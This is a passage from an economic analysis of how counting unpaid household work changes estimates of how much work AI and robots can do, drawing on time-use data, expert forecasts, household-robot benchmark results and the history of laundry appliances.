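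Some work is in the wrong row because the published categories are broad. The care row includes physical favours such as mowing a neighbour's lawn. About a quarter of volunteering time is spent on administration, which is probably digital. The unpaid total also excludes personal mail, email and messages, which take three minutes a day, although some of these must concern school or the household.

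A generous count would treat household management, all shopping and related travel, homework help and volunteers' administration as digital. These tasks make up 23 per cent of unpaid hours, so the digital share is between 5 and 23 per cent. The lower figure is closer to how people do the work now. They already use AI for some of it. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a study of browsing on home devices, found that private use of ChatGPT mostly accompanied productive online activities.

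### How much paid work could software do?

Unpaid work mostly happens at home, but hardly any of it could be done from another location. By contrast, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, estimate that software agents with no body could take over at least part of 51.9 per cent of task time in American jobs and 35.2 per cent in jobs worldwide.

Two language models rated 18,796 tasks from the O\*NET jobs database on a four-step scale. A task counts towards the 51.9 per cent if an agent could carry out substantial parts of it from start to finish, even if a person still had to do one essential step or check the result. Tasks that an agent could do entirely make up only 2.5 per cent of task time worldwide. One model's ratings put the world figure at 35.3 per cent and the other's at 51.4 per cent. The published estimate uses the lower rating for each task on which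 the models differ.

"Task time" is also a loose description, because the index weights each task by importance and frequency, not by how long it takes. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates hours by combining how often workers do each task with how long it takes each time. On an established measure, language models could speed up 44 per cent of a massage therapist's tasks, such as keeping treatment records, but those tasks take up only 16 per cent of the therapist's working time because most of the day goes on massage.

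Older estimates of how much work people could do remotely are lower. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) found that 37 per cent of American jobs could be done at home. These jobs tend to pay better, so they accounted for 46 per cent of wages. *Consequences of automating remote work*, by the research institute Epoch AI, looked at tasks instead of jobs and found that 34 per cent could be done remotely. But people could do all five of the most important tasks remotely in only 13 per cent of occupations.

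Fewer people work remotely than could do so. *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) found that Americans worked about 26 per cent of full paid days from home in July 2026. Over the previous year, 62 per cent of full-time employees worked entirely on site.

None of these measures matches the digital group exactly, but they suggest that roughly a third to a half of paid work can be done with just computers and phones, well above even the generous estimate of 23 per cent for unpaid work.

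The same difference appears in the paid jobs closest to housework. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño rank hand launderers and pressers last among 433 groups of occupations, with no task that an AI agent could take over even in part. In elementary occupations (simple manual jobs), the need for physical presence or handling affects 94 per cent of the work. Across all occupations, those that score higher on their index also tend to score lower on an older measure of exposure to robots, with a strong correlation of −0.74. Progress in office software is therefore a poor guide to how soon a machine could clean a bathroom.

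### Sorting by value

The makeup of unpaid work is almost the same whether it is measured in money or in hours. Bridgman divides the value of American household production in 2024 into seven services. The shares below add up to 101 per cent because of rounding.

| Service | Share of value | Main type of work |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing meals | 24% | Embodied |
| Housework | 19% | Embodied |
| Household management, gardening and maintenance | 18% | Embodied, with a digital part |
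| Transport | 16% | Embodied |
| Childcare | 12% | Relational |
| Shopping | 9% | Embodied, but could become more digital |
| Adult care | 3% | Relational |

"Household management" covers much more here than in the time-use table. It was worth $989 billion in 2024, while the 0.17 hours a day spent on finances and planning would be worth around $300 billion at about $18 an hour. This clearly digital work therefore makes up about 5 per cent of the total value of unpaid work, the same as its share of hours.

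Each activity's share of the value is close to its share of the hours because Bridgman values every hour at the same wage, that of a household worker. Meals and transport have a slightly larger share of value than of hours because their value includes the use of cookers and cars. A higher wage for care would make a bigger difference. If care were worth a third more per hour, its share of the value would rise from 15 to about 19 per cent.

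Including ingredients in the measure also raises meals' share from 24 to 38 per cent. That would overstate what a cooking robot does, since it doesn't produce the ingredients.

### The coverage formula

What changes a great deal between hours and money is the weight of unpaid work as a whole. If s is unpaid work's share of all work, then:

combined coverage = (1 − s) × paid coverage + s × unpaid coverage

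Suppose AI can do 60 per cent of paid work and 10 per cent of unpaid work. These numbers are only for illustration. In hours, unpaid work was 51 per cent of all American work in 2025, so s is 0.51:

0.49 × 60 + 0.51 × 10 = 34.5, or about 35 per cent

In money, household production was 16 per cent of extended GDP, so s is 0.16:

0.84 × 60 + 0.16 × 10 = 52 per cent

The same AI system therefore does most work when measured by value, but only about a third when measured by hours. Two people could disagree about whether it had passed OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" threshold without either having miscalculated.

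The result changes at the value of s that makes combined coverage exactly 50 per cent:

60 × (1 − s) + 10 × s = 50

60 − 50s = 50

s = 0.20

With these coverage figures, AI does most work if unpaid work is less than a fifth of the total, and doesn't if it is more than a fifth. For any other pair of figures, with paid coverage above 50 per cent and unpaid coverage below it:

break-even s = (paid coverage − 50) ÷ (paid coverage − unpaid coverage)

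Published estimates of unpaid work's share are both above and below 0.20. The table keeps coverage at 60 and 10 per cent and changes only the weight.

| Weight given to unpaid work | s | Combined coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (paid work only) | 0 | 60% |
| US share of extended GDP, Bridgman | 0.16 | 52% |
| US share of extended GDP, GAO upper figure | 0.20 | 50% |
| UK share of extended GDP | 0.34 | 43% |
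| Share of world working hours, from ILO figures | 0.41 | 40% |
| Share of US working hours | 0.51 | 35% |

With the GAO's upper figure, which appears to include secondary childcare, the result is almost exactly at the break-even point. Whether AI does "most work" could then depend on whether statisticians count secondary childcare as work, such as when a parent watches television with a toddler in the room.

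The 0.16 is probably too low for a measure of work, which should compare labour with labour. GDP includes profits and rent as well as pay, while the value of household production is mostly labour. If pay makes up half of a GDP of 100, paid labour is worth 50 and household production 19, so unpaid work's share is 19 ÷ 69, or about 0.28. Combined coverage then falls to 46 per cent, so "most" is false when work is measured by value too. Subtracting the cost of household equipment would lower the 0.28 slightly, but probably not to 0.20.

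The formula also works for a single industry, where s can be much larger. In 2024, households produced 59 per cent of the combined value added in food services and accommodation, the category in which Bridgman includes home cooking. If machines could do 90 per cent of the work in restaurants and hotels but only 10 per cent of home cooking, they would cover about 43 per cent of the combined total.

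### What if AI could do more?

Changing the assumed coverage shows how much the choice of weight matters at different stages of automation.

| Paid coverage | Unpaid coverage | Combined, by hours (s = 0.51) | Combined, by value (s = 0.16) | Break-even s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 32% | 48% | 0.11 |
| 60% | 0% | 29% | 50.4% | 0.17 |
| 60% | 10% | 35% | 52% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 30% | 45% | 55% | 0.33 |
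| 70% | 10% | 39% | 60% | 0.33 |
| 90% | 10% | 49% | 77% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0% | 49% | 84% | 0.50 |

If unpaid hours count as work, AI could do every paid job but no unpaid work and still not do most of the total hours. This is unlikely, because a machine that could cook, clean and mind children for pay could also do much of the same work unpaid.

If software alone can do only about half of paid work, reaching 70 or 90 per cent would require machines that can handle objects and move around. Those machines would also be more useful in a kitchen than software alone, though a home is less predictable than a factory. The two coverage figures are therefore likely to rise together once AI has done most of what it can at a computer, but they can move far apart before then.

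The formula also gives the share of unpaid work AI would have to do. If AI did 60 per cent of paid hours, it would also need to do about 40 per cent of unpaid hours to reach a majority of all hours. Household management, cooking, cleaning and laundry together make up 42 per cent of unpaid hours, so AI would have to take over nearly all of these tasks in a typical household before it did most work on the hours measure.

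Estimates for real software give a similar result. The figure for American jobs is 51.9 per cent, so by a loose standard AI agents can already help with most paid work by taking over parts of it. If they can also do the digital 5 per cent of unpaid work, the combined figure, weighted by hours, is only 28 per cent. The more generous estimate of 23 per cent for unpaid work raises it to 37 per cent. The paid figure is so close to half that, with the 5 per cent estimate, giving unpaid work any weight above about 4 per cent brings the combined figure below half.

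Counting unpaid work makes less difference in poor countries, where paid work is mostly physical too. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño estimate that agents can reach 48.7 per cent of paid task time in high-income countries and 22.5 per cent in low-income ones. In most countries, agents reach less than half of paid work even before unpaid work is counted.

The share of paid work that AI covers can also depend on whether it is measured in jobs or wages. In Dingel and Neiman's figures, remote work makes up 37 per cent of jobs but 46 per cent of wages. If AI could do exactly those jobs and the 5 per cent of unpaid work that is digital, it would cover about 21 per cent of all work by hours and 39 per cent by value. The share by value is nearly twice as high, partly because unpaid work is given a lower weight and partly because remote jobs pay well.

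### Work that loses its value

All these calculations use today's hours and wages, but automation changes both. Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, argues that if machines outperform people at most economically valuable work, that work will become less valuable and people will find other things to do. A thousand years ago, almost nobody could have imagined a software developer or a management consultant. He thinks it implausible that any technology would also outperform people at the new work they invent in response to it.

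Farming shows how the share of work automated depends on the denominator. It once employed most people, and machines now do much of what they did, but agriculture makes up only 1 to 2 per cent of American GDP, according to Epoch AI. Farm machinery therefore covers a huge share of the work of 1800 but a tiny share of today's economy, even though the machines are much better than they were.

The same thing could happen at home. Suppose a family does 10 hours of cleaning and 10 hours of childcare a week, each worth $18 an hour. A robot that does all the cleaning covers $180 of $360, or 50 per cent. If cheap robots then push the market price of cleaning down to $6 an hour, the cleaning is worth $60 and the total falls to $240. The robot's coverage drops to 25 per cent, though it still does all the cleaning, and does it just as well.

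Current hours are even less suitable. Once the robot takes over the cleaning, those 10 hours disappear from the family's time diaries, leaving only childcare, none of which the robot can do.

Work that is automated can shrink or grow as a share of the economy. Epoch AI contrasts farming, whose share shrank, with the British textile industry, which grew in importance after powered looms made cloth much cheaper. The difference depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one kind of work can replace another. The automated work's share of income shrinks when the elasticity is below one and grows when it is above one.

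Epoch AI's model of the economy shows how far apart the results can be:

output = A × [αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is the amount of remote work, N is the amount of other work, and A is the level of technology. The number α sets remote work's starting share, here 34 per cent. The elasticity of substitution is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ).

Suppose AI multiplies the amount of remote work by 100 while other work stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, remote work's share of income falls from 34 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. If it is 10, the share rises to 97 per cent. The AI system can do the same tasks in both cases, but the share of work it does, measured by current value, could be almost none or almost all depending on the elasticity.

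Epoch AI thinks a high elasticity is more likely, partly because American output fell by only 9.2 per cent in early 2020, when about a third of workers moved to remote work. It acknowledges that output may instead have held up because much office work could have been done remotely all along. The elasticity is probably lower within a household, because someone still has to cook dinner even if the family has a hundred times as many meal plans.

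### Fixing the weights

The usual way to keep a measure from moving like this is to fix its weights in a base year. A report on the speed of AI progress from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving defines its milestones as the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, "weighted by 2020 economic value". A measure of all work would similarly fix one year's paid and unpaid tasks, with their hours and wages. In the cleaning example, the robot would then stay at 50 per cent however cheap it became.

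Fixed weights also have weaknesses. Ordinary mechanisation could slowly take over half of a base year's tasks, as it did with farming, without any single system that people would call AGI. And if software became almost free while human manual labour remained scarce, people might see that humans still did most of the work and doubt that a threshold based on old weights meant much.

Weighting work by its current market value is suitable for measuring how much an economy still depends on human labour, but it can mislead about what machines can do. In a theoretical chapter on economic growth after AGI, Restrepo (2025) finds that people may keep doing some work that isn't essential to growth while labour's share of GDP falls towards zero. People in such an economy could still be busy all day, but this measure would barely count what they did.

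Old weights also miss new kinds of work, and fixing a base year doesn't answer that part of Togelius's argument. This is less of a problem for unpaid work than for jobs. People already cooked, cleaned and looked after children a thousand years ago, whereas jobs such as software development are recent. The make-up of American household production also changed little between 2003 and 2024. The share for meals rose from 20 to 24 per cent, and no other service's share moved by more than two percentage points.

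The paid tasks in a base-year list would therefore account for most of what goes out of date, and statisticians could update the list every few years and still publish results on the old weights. They would need to hold the unpaid share s constant as well as the individual tasks. Household production fell from 18 to 16 per cent of extended GDP between 2003 and 2024. In the example with 60 per cent coverage of paid work and 10 per cent coverage of unpaid work, that change alone would raise combined coverage from 51 to 52 per cent, even if AI did not improve.

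## How much unpaid work can AI and robots do?

The coverage examples assumed, for illustration, that AI can do 10 per cent of unpaid work. In 2020 and 2021, experts forecast that the real share would be about 27 per cent by 2026 and 39 per cent by 2031. Robots have improved quickly since then. The winner of a leading household robotics contest in 2026 completed 48 per cent of its test runs, compared with 12 per cent for the winner a year earlier. But those runs took place in simulated houses, and a humanoid robot now on sale for real homes still depends on human operators.

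### A forecast made in 2020 and 2021

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They had machine-learning researchers judge 70 occupations, then used an algorithm to extend those judgements to 632 more. In *The future(s) of unpaid work* (2023), Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues asked a similar question about housework and care. They treated the answers as particular people's forecasts rather than as facts about technology.

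They used the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s and 1960s. Participants answer alone, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and can then revise their own. The aim is to let people learn from one another without deferring to whoever is most senior or talks the most.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues identified 285 AI experts in the UK and Japan, 65 of whom took part. They interviewed ten of the experts to finalize a list of 17 tasks. The full panel then estimated what percentage of the time people now spend on each task could be automated in five and in ten years. "Automation" meant any use of AI technology, so a robot didn't have to do the whole task. The experts with the highest and lowest estimates explained their reasoning, and everyone saw the explanations before the final round. In that round, 57 of the 65 changed at least one answer,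 and the typical spread of the ten-year estimates (the standard deviation) fell from 28 to 24 percentage points.

On average, the panel expected 39 per cent of the time spent on a task to be automatable within ten years. The figure was 44 per cent for housework and 28 per cent for care. It was highest for grocery shopping, at 59 per cent, and lowest for physical childcare, such as washing and dressing a child, at 21 per cent.

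The 39 per cent figure is a simple average of the 17 tasks, so mending clothes counts as much as cooking. Weighting the forecasts by the hours Americans spent on each task in 2025, excluding travel and volunteering, gives about 30 per cent for 2026 and 42 per cent for 2031, so the simple average is not far off.

The low figures for care are harder to interpret. Lehdonvirta and colleagues told the experts to consider only what would be technically possible, but most of the explanations for low care estimates raised other concerns, such as whether parents would accept a machine minding their child, how it would affect the child's development, and privacy. One expert called childcare "the very last thing society will ever accept as suitable for automated services". Such a forecast depends on what parents will accept as well as what machines will be able to do, and a measure of what AI can do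 would need to separate the two.

Individual experts' estimates of the share of time spent on unpaid work that could be automated within ten years, averaged across tasks, ranged from 9 to 72 per cent. British experts averaged 42 per cent and Japanese experts 36 per cent. In the UK, men averaged 46 per cent and women 38 per cent, while in Japan men averaged 35 per cent and women 37.5 per cent.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that Japanese men saw little demand for such machines because many do hardly any housework. In a 2016 survey, only 52 per cent of Japanese men aged 20 to 59 reported doing any, compared with 88 per cent of British men in a similar survey. The explanation is plausible but speculative. Splitting 65 people by country and sex leaves an average of 16 per group, and the groups may also have differed in age.

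People from corporate laboratories and start-ups, who are presumably closest to building these products, gave the lowest average ten-year estimate, at 35 per cent. Academics averaged 40 per cent and people in business 42 per cent.

The panel was not a random sample, so its averages can't stand for the views of AI experts in general. It also finished in June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

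### From automation scores to hours saved

Members of the same research project also estimated how many hours automation could save. Hertog, Fukuda and colleagues (2023), in *The future of unpaid work*, did not use the panel's forecasts for this. They matched 19 household activities to similar paid occupations, such as cooking to cooks and laundry to launderers, and borrowed automation scores that other researchers had already given those occupations. They then applied the scores to British and Japanese time diaries:

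remaining time = current time × (1 − automation score)

If someone cooks for 60 minutes a day and cooking has a score of 0.8, 12 minutes remain.

They ran the calculation with Frey and Osborne's scores for the United States, the Nomura Research Institute's for Japan, and the Office for National Statistics' for England. The table compares some of them with the panel's ten-year forecasts from *The future(s) of unpaid work*. All figures are percentages.

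| Task | Expert panel | Frey and Osborne | Nomura | Office for National Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 46 | 80 | 46 | 62 |
| Dish washing | 47 | 77 | 92 | 69 |
| Cleaning | 46 | 66 | 99.5 | 68 |
| Pet care | 32 | 59 | 11 | 53 |
| Caring for an adult | 35 | 52 | 6 | 54 |
| Physical childcare | 21 | 8 | 0.3 | 56 |

The three sets of scores differ widely on single tasks, but the differences largely cancel out in the total. With any of the three, automation would save 50 to 60 per cent of the time people spend on unpaid work. Among people aged 20 to 59 who do such work, the saving on an average weekday would be as much as 3.5 hours for a Japanese woman, about 3 hours for a British woman, 1.5 hours for a British man and just under an hour for a Japanese man.

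Hertog and colleagues also estimated how many people outside the labour force could then take a job. Their upper limit was 9.3 per cent of working-age women in Japan and 5.8 per cent in the UK. Mothers of young children would save the most time but would be among the least likely to save enough for a job, because childcare takes up so much of the day and is hard to automate.

These estimated savings are probably too high. Hertog and colleagues point out that a laundry or a hotel can spread the cost of a machine over far more work than a family can. Some household tasks also lack a close match among paid occupations. Shopping, for example, gets the score for cleaners and maids because no paid occupation consists of doing a family's shopping.

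Two of the three sets of scores also do not measure time saved. Frey and Osborne's 80 per cent for cooking is the probability that machines can take over a cook's whole job, not the share of cooking they can do. Hertog and colleagues argue that probabilities and shares converge when added up over many activities. This is true of the average outcome, but the probabilities may not be independent. If one breakthrough in robotic hands would automate cooking, laundry and cleaning together, the saving is likely to be either very large or small, rather than the 50 to 60 per cent in between.

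The project's website uses the panel's forecasts multiplied by the share of people who said they would use the technology at home, according to Nihon University's *Data and Methods*. Those shares come from surveys of 24,727 people in Japan and 11,695 in the UK. For example, if a machine could do 46 per cent of the cleaning and half of all people would accept it, the result is 23 per cent. The 23 per cent is useful for predicting how households will spend their time, but a claim about what AI can do should use the 46 per cent.

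### A hundred chores in simulation

BEHAVIOR-1K is a benchmark of 1,000 everyday activities for robots. It started from what people do at home, unlike the benchmarks built on lists of paid jobs. According to *Why Automate This?* (Ray, Li and colleagues, 2025), its designers took about 2,000 tasks from time-use surveys and the how-to website WikiHow and asked 1,949 people how much they wanted a robot to do them.

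A yearly contest, the BEHAVIOR Challenge, uses some of these activities. The 2026 contest had 100 tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, set in seven simulated houses. The standard robot has wheels, a bending torso and two arms. Teams could train their systems on 20,000 demonstrations (about 1,950 hours) of people steering the simulated robot through the tasks.

During a test, the robot has only its own cameras and the readings from its joints. It can't look up where an object is in the simulation. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* sets a time limit of 1.5 times the average length of the human demonstrations, which took about six minutes. The main score, called the Q-score, gives partial credit:

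Q-score = goal conditions met at the end ÷ all goal conditions

Suppose a task is to put four plates in a cupboard. A robot that puts away three scores 0.75, but the run doesn't count as a full success.

The table shows results on hidden versions of the tasks. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports these results from the official leaderboard. Their own team came second in 2026.

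| Entry | Tasks | Time limit (× human average) | Q-score | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first place | 50 | 2.0 | 0.26 | 12.4% |
| 2026, first place | 100 | 1.5 | 0.68 | 48.2% |
| 2026, second place | 100 | 1.5 | 0.62 | 41.2% |
| 2026, third place | 100 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 39.6% |
| 2026, sixth place | 100 | 1.5 | 0.48 | 28.9% |

The rate of full success almost quadrupled in a year, despite the tighter time limit. Little of this increase came from the new tasks being easier. On public versions of the 50 tasks from 2025, He and colleagues' system succeeded 38.1 per cent of the time, compared with 11.2 per cent for the previous year's winner.

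One difficulty is that the right action can differ even when a robot sees the same thing. A robot facing a closed fridge may be about to fetch the milk or may have just put it back. He and colleagues gave their system images from the previous two seconds and a separate model that estimates how far the task has progressed. They also trained specialised versions for groups of tasks and for skills such as picking things up and opening doors. The basic system succeeded in 21.3 per cent of runs, and the full system in 40.9 per cent.

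General-purpose AI models can now control the robot too. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 tasks to an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September. The agent scored 0.64 on them, while the team's own specially trained model scored 0.11. The team, which won in 2025 and came ninth in 2026, picked those tasks because the agent had done better on them in trials, so the gap would be smaller across all 100.

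### Doing a chore once and doing it every time

A robot that has loaded a dishwasher once may not be able to do it reliably every evening. He and colleagues reported a success rate of 79.5 per cent when they took the best result from all their past attempts at each version of each task, which means that some version of their system had managed most of the chores at least once. The success rate for a single fixed system was about half as high.

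*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar gap. Its system, A2-MEAS, succeeded at least once on 88 of the 100 tasks but in only 45.4 per cent of all runs on the public versions of the tasks. An entry using the same method scored 32 per cent on the hidden versions. The score may have been lower because the team tuned its system to the public versions or entered an earlier system. The hidden versions don't seem to have been harder in general, because He and colleagues scored about the same on both.

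A success rate also differs from the share of time saved, which is what the expert panel forecast. Suppose a chore takes ten minutes by hand and checking the robot's work takes two. If the robot succeeds 48 per cent of the time and a person redoes the rest, the chore takes an average of 2 + 0.52 × 10 = 7.2 minutes of human time, a saving of 28 per cent. If each failure also leaves three minutes of mess to clear up, the saving falls to 12 per cent. Partial successes would help only if a person could easily finish what the robot left undone.

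The contest's average gives every task equal weight, so turning on a radio counts as much as cooking a meal, and the 48 per cent is not a share of household hours. The rules also rank systems only by the goal conditions they meet, with time and movement as tie-breakers. A robot could break a glass while clearing the table and still get full marks, unless a goal condition covered the glass.

### Real and unfamiliar homes

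The contest doesn't test whether a robot can do the tasks in an unfamiliar home. Teams get 200 demonstrations of each task, and the test versions differ from these in where the objects and the robot start. Larchenko and colleagues' trained model doesn't take instructions. It has a learned code for each of the 100 tasks, so it can't be told to do any others.

Tests on real robots have been narrower. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* covers 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings, including storing things, preparing food and using tools, with 20 attempts at each. The team's model succeeded 57.9 per cent of the time, compared with 26.7 per cent for π0.5, a widely used robot model.

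The same team had a robot make pour-over coffee, which takes about four minutes. When the robot failed at either of two steps in handling the filter and simply tried again, it recovered in 14 per cent of cases for one step and 8 per cent for the other. With an added component that used the history of the failed attempt, it recovered in 94 and 82 per cent. In a home, getting better at fixing mistakes may matter more than avoiding them, since a robot that notices a crooked filter and straightens it doesn't need a person standing by. But the team trained the component for those two steps, and many other things can go wrong in a kitchen.

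The best-known home humanoid is probably NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X. TIME's *1X Neo* (2026) lists it among the year's best inventions. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and 1X planned to put it in American homes in late 2026 (Mielnik, 2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). Its hands can sense touch and control their grip, but *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) notes that it still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

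For now, people do part of NEO's work. Mielnik reported in July that operators would steer the robot at first, which raises questions about privacy. In October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, described NEO as already on sale but run by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

A chore that a person does by remotely controlling a robot shouldn't count towards AI's coverage. If a family's robot folds the laundry while someone in an office controls its arms, the work has gone from an unpaid person to a paid one. A robot may also do part of a chore by itself and need an operator for the rest, so a fair measure would need to record how many minutes the operator spent on it, which viewers can't tell from a video of the robot folding shirts.

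Simpler machines already work without operators. Robot vacuum cleaners and mops succeed largely because they do one task on a flat floor. They made up most of the 18.6 million household robots sold worldwide in 2019, according to Hertog and colleagues. Industry bought about 373,000 robots that year.

### Cheaper than a person?

Some definitions of advanced AI require machines to do tasks more cheaply than people. At the replacement wage of $18 an hour, a $499 monthly robot subscription costs as much as 28 hours of a housekeeper's time, so the robot would have to do the equivalent of about 55 minutes of housekeeping a day to pay for itself.

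That's not much in a household where two adults each do more than three hours of unpaid work a day. Speed isn't very important, since a robot could take three hours to clean a kitchen overnight and nobody would mind. But if an operator also costs $18 an hour, 28 hours of steering would use up the whole subscription, leaving nothing to pay for the robot. The price therefore makes sense only if the robot soon does most of its work alone.

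General-purpose AI models also take time and money to run. In a system described by He and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra controls the simulated robot directly, and it succeeded on 37 of the 100 tasks with one attempt at each. Preparing for and carrying out a task took an average of more than 400 minutes and 70 million tokens (the pieces of text that AI models process and companies charge for).

People steering the robot needed about six minutes per task, which is worth $1.76 at a housekeeper's wage. AI would match that cost if a million tokens cost about 2.5 cents. This comparison overstates the AI's cost a little, because much of the preparation wouldn't need repeating each time. It also overstates the cost of human work, because a person would probably be faster with her own hands than with a simulated robot's. Smaller, specially trained models are much cheaper to run. The system built by He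 and colleagues fits on a single large graphics processor and chooses actions several times a second.

### Shopping, paperwork and care

Software can choose groceries or fill in forms without a robot, and the panel expected these tasks to be automated first. Its five-year forecast was 45 per cent for grocery shopping and 37 per cent for using services, a category that includes household management. Travel accounts for about two-fifths of the time Americans spend buying goods and services. If travel counts as part of the task, home delivery alone could nearly meet the forecast for groceries.

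AI's share of that is debatable, because paid workers still pick and deliver the order. Current models match professionals on many computer tasks, so they should easily handle paperwork such as a household budget, but the family still has to supply the bills, decide what it can afford and give permission to pay.

Teaching a child depends more on information than the other four care tasks do, and the panel gave it the highest forecast of the five, at 27 per cent for 2026 and 40 per cent for 2031. The scores for paid occupations are of little help here because they don't measure tutoring. Hertog and colleagues matched teaching a child to childcare workers, not to teachers.

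Physical care is much further from what the robot tests measure. Success in the BEHAVIOR Challenge depends on the state of objects, such as whether the food is in the fridge. A person being helped out of bed moves, may be frightened or refuse, and can be hurt, so a success rate of 48 per cent, or even 95 per cent, would be alarming.

Machines could still take over part of a carer's day without doing any hands-on care. A robot that cooked and cleaned would help with the housework involved in caring for an older person. It would help less during the hours that the diaries record as leisure, when the carer may mainly be there in case something happens. A monitoring system might cover some of that time, though the older person may value the company more than the supervision.

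### The 2026 forecasts against 2026

The panel forecast what would be possible, not what households would adopt, so today's time diaries can't be used to check its forecasts. The table makes a fairer comparison, between the panel's averages from *The future(s) of unpaid work* and what the available technology could do in an ordinary home. The last column is a judgement, because the robot tests don't report shares of time.

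| Task | Forecast for 2026 | Forecast for 2031 | Was the 2026 forecast met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 45% | 59% | Plausibly, if delivery by paid workers counts |
| Other shopping | 39% | 50% | Plausibly, on the same condition |
| Using services | 37% | 52% | Plausibly, for bookings and forms |
| Household cleaning | 34% | 46% | Partly, mainly for floors |
| Dish washing | 33% | 47% | Probably not |
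| Cooking | 32% | 46% | Probably not, despite progress in simulation |
| Ironing and folding | 31% | 44% | Probably not, though real robots have folded towels in tests |
| Laundry | 29% | 43% | Probably not |
| Teaching a child | 27% | 40% | Plausibly, for explaining but not for motivating |
| Gardening | 27% | 40% | Partly, where a robot can mow the lawn |
| Household and car maintenance | 25% | 36% | Unclear |
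| Caring for an adult | 24% | 35% | Probably not, except for related housework |
| Making and mending clothes | 22% | 29% | Unclear |
| Pet care | 21% | 32% | Unclear |
| Interacting with a child | 15% | 22% | Unclear, and depends on what counts as a substitute |
| Escorting a child | 14% | 24% | Probably not for young children |
| Physical childcare | 12% | 21% | Probably not |

The panel's forecasts seem to have been roughly right about software and too optimistic about robots' manual work. Its forecasts for 2031 could still be too low. If success rates in the BEHAVIOR Challenge kept rising as they did between 2025 and 2026, robots would complete nearly all of the challenge's tasks within a year or two, and the main test would then be how well they work in real homes.

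### Which chores people want to automate

Which tasks robots learn first may depend on what people want them to do. Ray and colleagues tested whether people most want to hand over the chores that take the most time. They compared the wishes recorded for BEHAVIOR-1K with the American Time Use Survey and a related survey of how people felt during each activity. They ranked activities by how much people wanted a robot to do them, by time spent and by each of six feelings, then calculated how closely the rankings matched. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, 0 no relationship and −1 opposite rankings.

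The time people spent on an activity had almost no correlation with their wish for a robot to do it (0.03). The correlation was −0.36 for happiness and 0.30 for pain, so people were more eager to automate activities that made them less happy or caused more pain. Stress predicted the wish among women but not among men.

Food and drink preparation takes more time than any other household activity in the study, but people wanted a robot for it least. Cleaning up afterwards, which people seem to like less than cooking, ranked high among the tasks they wanted a robot to do.

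Men were keener than women to automate laundry and sewing, on which men spend much less time, while women were keener to automate repairs and lawn care. Ray and colleagues suggest that both may simply want someone or something else to do these jobs.

These results are suggestive at best. The wishes and the time diaries came from different people, few of the participants had high incomes, and correlations can't show what causes the wish. Ray and colleagues also ran 42 comparisons between the wish for a robot and time or feelings, across the whole population and five subgroups. About two would look significant by chance even if nothing were related. But the lack of any link with time is consistent across all the groups. This matters for measuring automation because a company that builds what people ask for might start with cleaning bathrooms and dirty pans, and leave the work that takes up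 the most household time until last.

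## Does automating household tasks reduce the hours spent on them?

Automating a household task doesn't always reduce the time people spend on it. American women spent about as long on laundry in 1964 as in 1925, although electric washing machines had replaced the scrubbing board in most homes. Time falls only if people don't use the machine to do more:

hours spent = amount done ÷ amount done per hour

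A machine lets a household do more work per hour. If each shirt takes a third as long to wash but the family washes three times as many, it spends the same number of hours on washing. AI could therefore meet a milestone based on what machines can do without meeting one based on how many hours they save.

### Faster washing, more laundry

*Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) describes one of the few direct tests of how much time appliances save. In 1945 and 1946, a rural electrification agency timed 12 American farm wives doing laundry with and without electrical equipment. Without the equipment, one of them, Mrs Verett, took about four hours to wash a 38-pound load and four and a half hours to iron it. With an electric washer, dryer and iron, the washing took 41 minutes and the ironing an hour and three-quarters. The whole job was three and a half times as fast,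 and she walked about a tenth as far.

National averages show no such saving. Women averaged 5.8 hours of laundry a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964. The best-known explanation, from the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan's book *More Work for Mother* (1983), is that families began changing their sheets and underwear more often. Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?* makes the same argument. By the 1980s the average housewife was washing roughly ten times as much, by weight, as her mother had. At Mrs Verett's pace that would have taken far longer than before, unless families also stopped ironing most of it, which no-iron fabrics allowed from the early 1960s.

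Some work also moved from paid workers to family members. Many households, including some poor ones, had paid a laundress or a commercial laundry before they bought a washing machine. The number of domestic servants fell from about 91 per 1,000 households in 1910 to 58 in 1920, and many wives took over the cleaning with a vacuum cleaner. Cars had a similar effect, because grocers stopped delivering and doctors stopped making house calls. By 1974 women spent about one full working day a week on the road and in shops, compared with less than two hours a week in the 1920s.

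Medicine, by contrast, reduced the hours spent on care. A mother might once have nursed a child through measles for a month, or through pneumonia for six months. Vaccines and antibiotics removed most of this work without automating the nursing itself.

### Why the estimates disagree

The sociologist Joann Vanek drew wide attention to this question in 1974 with her Scientific American article *Time Spent in Housework*. She found that women without paid jobs did as much housework as women had 50 years earlier, while employed women did less.

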